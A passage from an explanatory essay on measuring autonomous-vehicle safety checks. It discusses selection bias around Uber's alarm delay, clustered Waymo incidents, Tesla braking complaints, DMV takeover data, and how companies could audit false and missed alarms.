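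The bias also affects how harmful a design choice looks. Uber's one-second delay is in the record because it preceded a death. If it had prevented a rear-end collision on an earlier drive, there would have been nothing to investigate. The delay's total effect therefore can't be calculated from one crash, though that doesn't make it a good decision, since Uber relied on a distracted operator to cover it.

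Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Waymo's June filing describes 13 freeway events, but they happened on only three dates, when several cars with the same software met similar conditions and made the same mistake, so they are closer to three independent observations than 13. The 11 events in October and November do not show whether the June software helped or hurt, because that depends on how many closed lanes the cars met in each period. Complaints about Tesla's braking are equally hard to turn into a rate. There was about one for every 1,200 cars, but a driver may not report an event, or may describe several in one complaint.

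The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million miles of testing in a year, along with incidents in which a safety driver took control. The mileage provides a denominator for calculating rates, but takeovers are a poor proxy for missed alarms, because the driver may have intervened before the check had time to act or when the car would have coped on its own.

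The companies are in a much better position because their cars can record every alarm and the sensor data around it. They could review a random sample of alarms to estimate how many were false. Finding missed errors is harder because they would also have to examine drives without alarms, which are far more common.
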